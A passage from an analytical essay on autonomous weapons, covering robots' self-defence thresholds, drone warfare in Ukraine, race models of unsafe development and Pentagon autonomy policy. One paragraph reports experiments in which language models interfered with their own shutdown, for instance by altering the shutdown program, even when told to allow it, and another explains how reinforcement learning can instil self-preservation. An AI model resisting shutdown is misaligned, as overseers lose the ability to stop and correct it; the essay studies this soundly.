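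ArmyInform's *R-60 Missile on a “Geran”* (2025) reports what Ukrainian military intelligence found when it examined the design. Two cameras send pictures through a Chinese radio modem to an operator, who probably gives the command to launch on seeing an aircraft. The missile then homes in on the heat of the aircraft's engine by itself. In another possible arrangement, the missile locks on first and the operator decides whether to launch it. In either version, the drone is therefore not an autonomous weapon, at least when it fires the missile. The missile's targets are the crewed aircraft that hunt drones.

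In January 2026 Russia tried a shoulder-fired Verba missile on a Shahed, and in May a Ukrainian interceptor apparently brought down another drone carrying an R-60. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s drones are trying to dogfight. They probably can’t beat F-16s* (2026) counts three such documented cases in five months and finds no evidence that any of the drones had fired its missile. Border guards shot down one drone whose missile pointed backwards, presumably to target helicopters approaching from behind (Militarnyi's *Russia Reverses R-60 Missiles on Shahed Drones to Counter Ukrainian Helicopters*), and 112.ua reports an R-60 on the fast Geran-4. According to Babel's *Russia first used new “Geran-5” strike drone during attacks on Ukraine*, Russia has considered a more modern missile, the R-73, for the Geran-5.

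A Ukrainian Mi-24 helicopter crashed on 17 December 2025, killing its crew of four. EurAsian Times' *1st Air-To-Air Kill For Russian Interceptor Drone* raises the possibility that a Geran shot it down or rammed it. The helicopter may well have been hunting drones, but its pilots could also have flown into the ground while lining up a shot. No wreckage or video points to a missile, so the crash is poor evidence that the weapon works.

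The missiles may be useful to Russia even if they never hit anything. Aircrews cannot tell in advance which Shaheds carry one, so a few armed drones could make crews wary of all Shaheds. The US Air Force tried to deter Iraqi fighters in the same way in 2002, when they were harassing its Predator drones, by fitting some Predators with Stinger missiles. One Predator fired on an attacking MiG-25 and lost the fight. The Iraqis reportedly did not try to shoot down any more American drones, although the invasion of Iraq soon left them little time to do so. In Ukraine, warier aircrews would let more Shaheds reach the cities, so the missiles could indirectly lead to civilian deaths.

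The radio link affects the restraint margin more than the missile does. The operator may be hundreds of kilometres away, and the video arrives with a noticeable delay, probably of seconds. An F-16 is so much faster than a Shahed that the operator is unlikely to aim the missile at it in time. A helicopter or a slow propeller aircraft is an easier target. A designer could remove the delay by letting the drone's software choose when to launch, and TWZ expects some degree of autonomous targeting on these drones if they do not have it already. Marine Technology News' *Uncrewed Boats Are Changing the Way Wars Are Fought at Sea* (2023) similarly predicts that faster combat will make human decisions "increasingly redundant" for naval drones.

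Self-protection is an unusually strong reason for autonomy. A three-second delay usually doesn't matter when an operator is attacking a fixed target such as a bridge, but it is too long when the operator is defending a drone against a fighter. If software decides when to fire, someone has to set its firing threshold, and that person may be thinking mainly about how many drones come back or get through.

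### Should a rescue robot carry a gun?

The view that a machine should never shoot to save itself is hardest to defend for robots that carry wounded soldiers off the battlefield. Ukraine already uses ground robots for this work, as The Strategist's *Ground robots are transforming battle-casualty evacuation in Ukraine* describes. The Geneva Conventions forbid attacks on medical personnel, but soldiers sometimes attack them, and human medics may carry small arms to defend themselves and their patients. Retter (2024), in *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield*, argues that rescue robots should have the same right. She assumes that the robot itself would decide whether to shoot.

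Retter's case for defending a patient is straightforward, because a human life is at stake and the patient may be too badly hurt to fight back. Defending an empty robot is harder to justify. Medics may shoot in self-defense because nobody expects them to sacrifice their lives, but that reason doesn't apply to a robot. Retter answers that the law also protects empty ambulances because later patients will need them, so a robot may defend itself in order to rescue the next soldier.

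That argument would greatly change the result of the checkpoint formula. Suppose the robot is worth 5, and one more soldier will die if it is destroyed. L is then 105 and the threshold is 0.49, the same as if the soldier were already on the stretcher. A sentry robot's owner could reason the same way about everyone it might guard next month, which would remove most of the restraint margin. The comparison with ambulances is also too weak to support Retter's conclusion, because a rule against attacking an empty ambulance does not by itself permit the ambulance to kill someone who attacks it.

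Retter wants designers to require a high degree of certainty that an attack is both real and unlawful before the robot uses force, however valuable the robot is. The robot should speak to the people approaching, try non-lethal force before lethal force, and use its durability to find out what they intend. It could wait until somebody shot at it, and it could place itself between the gunfire and the patient. Her proposal draws on Arkin's work and would arm the robot while keeping most of the restraint he proposed.

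An armed medical robot that fires only after being shot at avoids some of the legal difficulties. The law does not let a medic open fire to avoid capture, or to stop enemy soldiers from checking that the medical work is genuine. A soldier who runs up to inspect the robot may look like one who has come to kill the patient, and battlefield noise makes his shouted instructions hard to interpret. If the robot shoots a soldier who only came to inspect it, it may lose its legal protection and be worse off than if it had no gun. But if the robot waits to be shot at, the first bullet can kill a patient it is carrying, whichever way it turns.

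Armies may have their own reason to leave guns off rescue robots. Medics must protect wounded enemies as well as their own wounded, so an armed rescue robot that followed the law would sometimes have to shoot at soldiers of the army that built it. Retter accepts this because human medics have the same duty, but a general may not accept it. She also concludes that armies should use human medics or unarmed robots until the technology is good enough.

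Unarmed robots already provide much of the benefit. *An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime* observes that an army sending a drone to collect casualties risks almost nothing except equipment. If soldiers destroy some of the robots, the army can send any spares it has.

### Accepting the losses

The main alternative to machines that protect themselves is machines cheap enough to lose, which both sides in Ukraine use on a scale that no crewed force could sustain. Ukraine says its interceptor systems shot down more than 33,000 Russian drones of various types in March 2026, or more than 1,000 a day (*Ukraine says it shot down 33,000 Russian drones in March*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Very few of those drones can have carried missiles to defend themselves.

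Prices explain part of this. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Ukraine’s 412th Nemesis Brigade Achieves First USV-Launched Interceptor Kill Against Shahed* values a Shahed at $48,000 to $100,000, an interceptor drone at about $5,000 and a conventional air-defence missile at up to $1 million. On the night of 9 January 2026, Russia launched 242 attack drones, and Ukraine's defences stopped 226. If all 242 had cost $48,000 each, Russia would have paid about $730,000 for each of the 16 that got through. The true figure was probably lower, because some were Gerberas, which are cheaper than Shaheds.

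Drone boats also benefit from being expendable. In one attack in the Black Sea, operators lost contact with their Magura boats as the boats closed on a Russian ship. After regaining contact, they chased the ship for six hours until its crew ran out of ammunition. Some of the boats ran out of fuel and others were damaged. A crewed boat could hardly have stayed under fire for that long.

A cheap machine is not necessarily a careful one, however. A Shahed flies into the target its operators have chosen, and losing 90 per cent of the Shaheds does not make the rest less dangerous to people at a power station. Low cost preserves a restraint margin only in a machine that is supposed to hold fire. Cheap machines may also have poorer sensors, which make waiting less useful.

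High losses can also make some self-protection worth buying, even for a cheap drone. On the figures for that January night, equipment that added 10 per cent to the price of every drone would have paid for itself if two more of the 242 had got through. A rear camera might be enough to achieve this. This helps to explain why Russia keeps adding cameras, manoeuvres and missiles even though it accepts enormous losses.

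The Sea Baby began as an uncrewed boat that blew itself up on its target, but Naval News describes the new version as reusable. It carries a gun or rocket launcher and is expected to return, so its owner has more to lose if a helicopter attacks it.

The same pressure applies to uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters, which cost more. In 2024 the US Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build the first of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that would fly alongside crewed jets and carry air-to-air missiles for use against enemy aircraft. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary at the time, expected each to cost up to a third as much as an F-35 fighter, or tens of millions of dollars. Officials said that a human would authorise the use of weapons. Such a drone is too expensive to throw away like a Shahed, so its owner has a reason to give it decoys or jammers. If the drone is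 protecting a pilot, L also includes the pilot's life.

### Survival learned in training

Software that learns by trial and error can acquire a form of self-protection that nobody designed. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives points for good results, and gradually favours the actions that earn the most. If a destroyed robot stops earning points, the program learns to avoid destruction.

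A simplified example shows how this could lower a firing threshold. Suppose a sentry robot earns r points for every second it stays on duty. Designers usually count later points for less, multiplying them by a number γ, between 0 and 1, for each second of delay. The future points that an attacker would take away by destroying the robot then add up to about

L = r / (1 − γ)

Suppose r is 1 and the robot loses 100 points for shooting a harmless driver, so C is 100 as before. If γ is 0.90, L is 10 and the threshold is 0.91. If γ is 0.99, L is 100 and the threshold is 0.50, the same as for a crew of soldiers. An engineer might choose the higher γ only to make the robot plan further ahead, without noticing that this also lowers the threshold for shooting. An engineer who notices the effect can easily cancel it, for example by crediting a destroyed robot with the points it would have earned.

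This kind of training has attracted the most attention in air combat. In August 2020 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16s against one another using only guns. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. It often flew straight at its opponent and fired head-on, which Air Force pilots are not allowed to do in training because the aircraft could collide. It also had perfect information about the other aircraft's position, which no real pilot has.

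Heron's program took risks that a pilot would avoid, so training in a simulator does not always teach software to protect itself. The rewards used in training determine how cautious it becomes. Lockheed Martin's team, which came second, used different rewards to train an "aggressive shooter" and a "conservative shooter", and another part of the program switched between them during a fight. The trials provide almost no evidence about restraint, however, because every aircraft the programs met was an enemy and they never had to decide whether one was an airliner.

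Later tests moved from simulators to real aircraft but were still contests between two known opponents. In September 2023, learned software flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots aboard who could take over. The software had to follow the safety rules for training flights, so its designers did not have to rely on rewards alone to limit the risks it took.

Experiments with language models, the software behind chatbots, have made self-preservation in machines a more familiar worry. In 2025 and 2026 researchers found that some models, when given a task and told that a shutdown was coming, sometimes interfered with the shutdown, for instance by changing the program meant to switch them off. Some did so even after being explicitly told to allow it. How often this happened varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instructions.

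It is disputed whether these models were protecting themselves or trying to finish their task. The difference might not matter much for a weapon, since a sentry is just as dangerous whether it shoots to protect itself or to finish its task. But the best-known experiments were run on computers, often in invented scenarios, and did not require a model to judge whether an approaching person was hostile. The drones in the Black Sea and over Ukraine mostly rely on remote operators, navigation software and image recognition. So far, the shutdown experiments are a reason to test for the same behaviour in any weapon that uses a language model, but they provide little evidence about the weapons now in use.

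## How rivalry between states affects design choices

Designers respond to what their rivals are building as well as to attacks on their own machines. Suppose two countries are each developing a checkpoint robot, and one wants six more months to find out how often its robot mistakes a family car for a bomber's. If the other country will field its robot next month, the first will feel pressure to cut that testing short. Competition of this kind could weaken restraint even if nobody ever attacked a robot.

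### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents the best-known model of such a race. They modelled the race to build the first very powerful AI, but they think the model also applies to other technologies in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

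A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own safety level, each team chooses

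s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is therefore 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. A team in a crowded race will probably lose anyway, so it has less to fear from making its own victory dangerous.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity between teams. When enmity is 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.5, but a lead of 0.1 gives only 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader took more precautions, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to take fewer and overtake it.

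The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Adding rivals can lower the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team seldom beats four others. When μ, the importance of capability, is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

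Two of the model's assumptions fit weapons badly. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the model treats a disaster as equally bad for every competitor. A robot that shoots a harmless driver is a disaster for his family, but it may do little harm to the army that built it, so the army has even less reason for caution than the teams in the model. The model also has only one winner, while an army whose robot arrives six months late still gets a useful robot. That should reduce the pressure, at least in peacetime.

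The risk of a shared disaster might not restrain competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AI with abilities as general as a person's. The players in this model deploy early however large the catastrophe would be, because their fear of coming second outweighs the caution that a worse possible mistake would normally encourage.

### A race for money

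These results follow from assumptions about rational players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a similar race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival technology companies.

In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

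The size of the prize made Unsafe tempting even for the 90 per cent group. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe would each earn about 7 on average. But a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would win the prize with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and would earn about 99 on average.

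From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). The 10 per cent group, which they added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. The researchers had also predicted that players' taste for risky gambles would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no clear link.

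The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. In the main analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, the probability of choosing Unsafe would rise from 50 to about 65 per cent. Some of this increase may come from pairs that were reckless throughout. In an analysis that allows for such differences between pairs, the ratio was about 1.3, and a result at least that strong would occur by chance nearly 6 per cent of the time if the rival's choice had no effect.

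The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers acknowledge that they looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed.

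The experiment therefore gives modest support to the idea that people match a rival's recklessness. It cannot show that competition made them reckless, because nobody played without a rival for comparison. The players also risked only a few pounds of their own, whereas a weapons designer who skips a test mostly endangers other people. This could make the designer bolder than the players, or more careful if he thinks about those people.

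### How jamming cuts the link to the operator

The war in Ukraine is the best-documented case of rivalry changing a weapon's design. The restraint at stake there is human approval of each strike, which does not guarantee patience. An operator can approve a strike after a hurried glance, while a robot with a high firing threshold could wait a long time and then fire without human approval. Both kinds of restraint put a side at a disadvantage when its opponent is competing hard.

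Most drones in this war have a human pilot, who usually steers by video that the drone sends back over a radio link. A jammer drowns out the link with noise on the same frequencies. Jamming works best near the target, where the drone is close to the jammer, the pilot's signal is weak, and a low-flying drone may drop behind trees or buildings. The video breaks up in the last few seconds and the drone misses. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) cites a 2026 account in which about nine in ten strikes by exploding drones fail because of jamming or because the target is beyond radio range.

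Terminal guidance lets a drone reach its target without a radio signal. The pilot marks a target, such as a truck, while the picture is still clear. The software then finds the target in each new video frame and steers towards it. By late 2025 some Ukrainian drones could chase and hit a target in this way. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from an American think tank, describes software that recognises and tracks targets and handles the last stretch of the flight, but typically does not carry out the whole process of finding, choosing and attacking a target.

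The military gain can be very large. If 10 of every 100 drones hit their targets and guidance raised that to 50, an army would get five times as many hits from the same drones. The cheap robot at the checkpoint let through only 1.6 more attackers out of 20 when it waited for a third look. An army loses far more by insisting on a radio link under heavy jamming than the robot's owner lost by having it wait, so anyone generalizing from Ukraine would probably overestimate how quickly an army would give up a restraint margin.

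A person still chooses the target, so a drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon. But the pilot may be unable to call off the strike after the drone locks on. A drone that locks on from 500 metres away and flies at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to arrive. If it has lost its link, nobody can stop it when a child walks up to the target. Before terminal guidance, a drone that lost its link would probably miss, so enemy jamming sometimes protected bystanders by accident.

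Designers can counter jamming without giving software more control. Both armies also use drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable that unreels in flight and cannot be jammed. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but the pilot sees the target until impact.

Opponents have also started to think about how to fool the software. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("Development can no longer be stopped", 2026) discusses dummy targets as a defence against AI guidance. An owner who loses a drone to a wooden tank has a reason to make the software better at identifying targets. That could make the drone less likely to strike the wrong object, at least when it is looking for tanks.

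### When the software chooses the target

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

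Russian operators sent a drone to a petrol station, but Ukrainian officials and outside specialists believe that software picked the exact target on arrival. The software had apparently learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and blew up before it reached the tanks.

Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The two that the reporters saw each contained a small civilian Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The data on the computer from the strike was not encrypted, so specialists could see the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the kinds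 of object it was supposed to attack.

Most of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in publicising it, and the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. But reporters photographed the computers from other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. A pilot could not have steered a drone with no antenna by radio at the end of its flight, so software probably chose the final target. That would make the Molniya an autonomous weapon, though one with a narrow choice of targets.

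It is less clear that the software caused the deaths. People had chosen a petrol station in a city as the target, and the drone killed bystanders because it steered badly. A piloted drone might have killed the same three people, though its pilot could have seen them and chosen to turn away. Neither account mentions any check for people near the tanks. Software that checks only whether an object is a propane tank leaves out C, how bad it is to kill someone harmless. A high threshold would therefore make it less likely to mistake something else for a tank, but wouldn't protect anyone standing beside a real one.

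Ukraine has reportedly run similar experiments. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) cites a *New Scientist* report of a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten small drones flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they met. They killed two Russian soldiers, according to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

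| What the software does | What a person still chooses | State of use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds its way by camera | The destination and the target | In use; American cruise missiles had an early version in the 1980s |
| Follows a marked target to impact | The target | In wide use on both sides |
| Picks an object at the destination | The place and the kinds of object | Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, according to Ukraine |
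| Attacks whatever it meets in an area | The area | One reported Ukrainian test, unconfirmed by the government |

Ukrainian intelligence has reported Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose their own targets, according to a Molfar Intelligence Institute study in AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (a Ukrainian article on Russia's long-range autonomous weapons). Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is also testing software in Crimea that does this, although no deaths have been reported there. Ukraine's stated policy is that a human keeps control of the final decision, which is compatible with these tests only if the policy covers weapons in regular service and not experiments.

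Ukraine's government cites competition with Russia as one reason for its interest in autonomy. In March 2026 it opened its battlefield data to partners for training AI models, and Fedorov, then still minister, said that "we must outperform Russia in every technological cycle". He also wants to save soldiers. In an interview after the government dismissed him, he said that "whenever possible, combat operations should be carried out by robots and drones" (NV, *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*). *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports that he expected the programme to continue.

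Saving soldiers' lives is a strong reason to send machines to the front, but it does not settle who should approve their shots. A pilot controlling the machine remotely is also out of danger when, for example, a suspicious car approaches a checkpoint. Jamming connects the two questions, because a machine that loses contact with its pilot must either stop fighting or fight without human control.

### What the public will accept

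Public opposition to autonomous weapons depends on the circumstances, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz showed in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Earlier surveys had found that most Americans disliked the weapons, but those surveys had asked about them in isolation. Horowitz ran two survey experiments in which he varied what people read before answering. Support rose when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing such weapons, and also when they read that the weapons would protect American troops.

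A government that wants to build the weapons is likely to emphasise these two conditions, and both exist in Ukraine. Public opinion therefore does little to restrain a state that believes its rival is ahead. However, people answering a survey have not seen a machine kill a family by mistake, and Horowitz did not ask how long a machine should wait before it fires.

A later experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), comes closer to that question, though it did not repeat Horowitz's test of rivalry. It found that Americans' attitudes to autonomous weapons depended heavily on whether they believed these would make more mistakes than weapons under human control. A government could use that finding to promote a weapon that makes few mistakes, or it could simply advertise accuracy figures as flattering as those Schwarz and Renic traced to a promotional video.

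### Why armies may still want careful weapons

Testing that protects bystanders can also help a weapon hit its intended target, whereas precautions in the race model only slow a team down. The drone in Zaporizhzhia missed the propane tanks. Other AI-equipped drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so Ukraine could study their computers. Russia might have done better to work on the drones for a few more months before using them.

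An unpredictable weapon is also dangerous to the army that owns it. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew accepted the classification and fired in self-defence. Such accidents give commanders good reason to distrust weapons that are too quick to fire in self-defence.

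The risk of friendly fire pushes designers to distinguish friends from enemies, which is a different task from distinguishing enemies from civilians. This pressure is strongest where an army's own soldiers and aircraft are close by. A Molniya flying to Zaporizhzhia is unlikely to meet Russian forces, so its designers could ignore the problem. The same would be true of a robot patrolling alone at an isolated checkpoint, where the restraint margin should be largest.

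It is also unclear whether a state gains by racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about general AI rather than weapons, accepts that many people see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that these people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race too. The second argument applies well to drones. Russia's targeting computer is an ordinary commercial product, so Ukraine or anyone else can copy the idea quickly, and any lead is likely to be short.

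### Is it an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argued that competition in military AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race, which requires rivals to expand their forces or spending unusually fast in response to each other. He noted that military AI made up too small a part of defence budgets, and that AI is a general technology whose uses are mostly not weapons. He still worried that states might skimp on testing in order to field systems before their rivals.

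Drone production in Ukraine has since weakened Scharre's objection about spending. Dasdan reports that the country produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and expected to make more than 4.5 million in 2025. But most of those had human pilots, so the figures show a race to build drones and are weaker evidence about autonomy. His worry about testing fits the Zaporizhzhia strike better than his argument about definitions does.

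The name matters because it can make the outcome seem inevitable. Matthijs Maas, whose 2019 study of nuclear arms control Dasdan cites, argues that states can manage, redirect or stop arms races. Dasdan is more pessimistic, but he says the drone war illustrates competitive pressure and doesn't test whether an agreement would hold, since Russia and Ukraine never had one on drones.

He also does not assume that a limit would benefit both countries. In a prisoner's dilemma it would, and the only difficulty is that neither trusts the other to comply. In a war, a limit may favour one side. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and uses machines partly to compensate, so it could reasonably refuse a limit on autonomy even if it were certain that Russia would comply.

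## What can keep restraint in place

An army can restrict its own machines without waiting for its opponent to agree to a limit. The most direct restriction would be a rule that a machine may not use lethal force merely to save itself. Corn's wording and the French law of self-defence are similar.

### A ban on killing to save a machine

A commander's orders could allow the system to use lethal force in defence only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury to a person. The orders could also state that damage to the system, or its capture or loss, does not count as such a threat.

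The programmer would leave the machine's own worth out of L, so that L counted only the people an attacker would harm. For a robot alone at the barrier, L would be 0 and the firing threshold 1, so the robot would never fire. In Arkin's ethical governor, the ban would be another prohibition on its list, blocking any defensive shot unless the robot had identified a person in danger.

| The robot at the checkpoint | Threshold if its worth counts | Threshold under the ban |
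|---|---|---|
| Cheap robot, alone | 0.95 | Never fires |
| Costly robot, alone | 0.67 | Never fires |
| Cheap robot, alone, with codes worth 45 aboard | 0.67 | Never fires |
| Cheap robot ahead of its crew, whom one in five attackers would reach | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Cheap robot beside its crew | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The cheap robot already fires only at near certainty, so the ban may look unnecessary for it. The ban also increases the owner's losses, measured by the owner's own values. Over 1,000 cars, a cheap robot that fires after three positive looks gives its owner a loss of about 39, with 27 from lost robots and 12 from harmless drivers shot. Under the ban, all 20 attackers destroy a robot, for a loss of 100.

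Those figures assume that each look provides independent evidence. If the looks only repeat one another, as with the drivers whose brakes had failed, the robot shoots 49 harmless people, a loss of 4,900. The ban is justified if the chance that the software contains this mistake is little more than 1 per cent. For the costly robot, the chance would have to be about 12 per cent, so owners of expensive machines would have a much better argument for an exemption.

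Opponents would soon notice that lone robots never shoot. If that tripled the number of attackers to 60, the owner of the cheap robots would need to put the chance of a serious software mistake at about 5 per cent for restraint to be worthwhile, which is still easy to believe of new software in a war. The owner could also reduce the losses with armour, evasion and non-lethal force, all of which the ban permits.

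Commanders could exploit the rule too. An officer who posts one soldier beside each robot lowers the threshold to about 0.50, and one who interprets "in the vicinity" broadly may not need to post anyone. The orders would have to specify which people count, for example only those whom the robot or its operator has located and whom this attacker could hurt now. That would exclude Retter's future patients. It would also exclude the people a bomber kills an hour later because nobody has replaced the robot, which is a drawback of the rule.

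If a robot's memory holds secrets, such as where a patrol sleeps, an officer can also get around the ban by arguing that the robot's capture would endanger people. Wiping the data would remove that excuse. An armed robot is a harder case, because whoever carries it off gains a working machine gun. A lock that disables the gun when someone lifts the robot would remove most of that danger, if it worked.

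In wartime the ban would need a different form, because a robot is allowed to fire on enemy soldiers who threaten nobody. The ban could still specify that an attack on the robot gives it no extra authority to fire and does not lower the certainty required in identifying a target.

### The Pentagon's directive

In November 2012, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Robert Work, who later held Carter's post, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that commanders must exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and that senior officials approve or reject new uses of autonomy.

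The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires people who use these weapons to follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. A commander could therefore use his rules of engagement to ban killing people to save a machine, without any change to the directive, and his successor could drop the ban just as easily.

The strictest part of the policy is the senior review. Before 2023, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries had to certify that a proposed weapon met 11 additional requirements. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* treats the fact that nobody in the department had even tried to pass this review as proof of its rigour. Human Rights Watch (2023) has less confidence in the review because senior officials can waive it "in cases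 of urgent military need". The review may discourage proposals in peacetime, but a waiver would be easiest to get in a war in which opponents were destroying robots every day.

The department has given up at least one promising weapon out of caution. Its Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small flying weapon, was meant to find ballistic missile launchers that had been hidden after firing. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but Work reports that officials never fielded it because they feared it would attack the wrong thing. A data link to a human operator could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and opponents could have interfered with it. Officials might have chosen differently if they had been losing a war.

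American designers have usually limited what types of target autonomous weapons can attack, where they search and for how long. An opponent can exploit such limits by disguising a launcher or driving it out of the search area. The limits reduce a weapon's effectiveness less when few civilians are nearby. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979, released a torpedo at Soviet submarines but not at surface ships. It could fire quickly because there was no civilian traffic at that depth.

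In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September, though it is unclear whether the department met it. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, calls for AI systems that respect "the chain of command and operational authorities". This concerns who is in charge, so a machine with a threshold of 0.50 can comply as well as one with a threshold of 0.95.

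CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision schedule before. Yearly reviews could catch outdated rules sooner, but they also give anyone who finds the safeguards inconvenient a regular chance to remove them.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), worried about the revision, warned in a letter to Hegseth that a foreign power could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops, so that the host country would restrict or close American bases. At the checkpoint, such an opponent could tamper with the brakes of a family's car and film the machine firing on it. Opponents can therefore also exploit a low firing threshold, and an army that fears this has a military reason to keep the threshold high.

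The policy has few people to enforce it. Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The June memorandum places accountability in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

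Suppliers have tried to impose limits of their own. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions". A departmental order also called for a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. A supplier's refusal can delay one army, but that army can look for another supplier. The refusal has no effect on a rival whose drones carry an ordinary commercial computer.

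### Legal reviews and Ukraine's guidelines

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Scharre said in a Harvard International Review interview, *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, that many states reveal little about these reviews, or even about whether they have a procedure for them.

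Software can also change after the review that takes place before a weapon enters service. Lawyers might approve a sentry robot with a confidence threshold of 0.95, and its owner might later lower the threshold to 0.67 without changing the hardware. A ministry in a hurry could classify the change as maintenance and skip the second review that a careful ministry would require.

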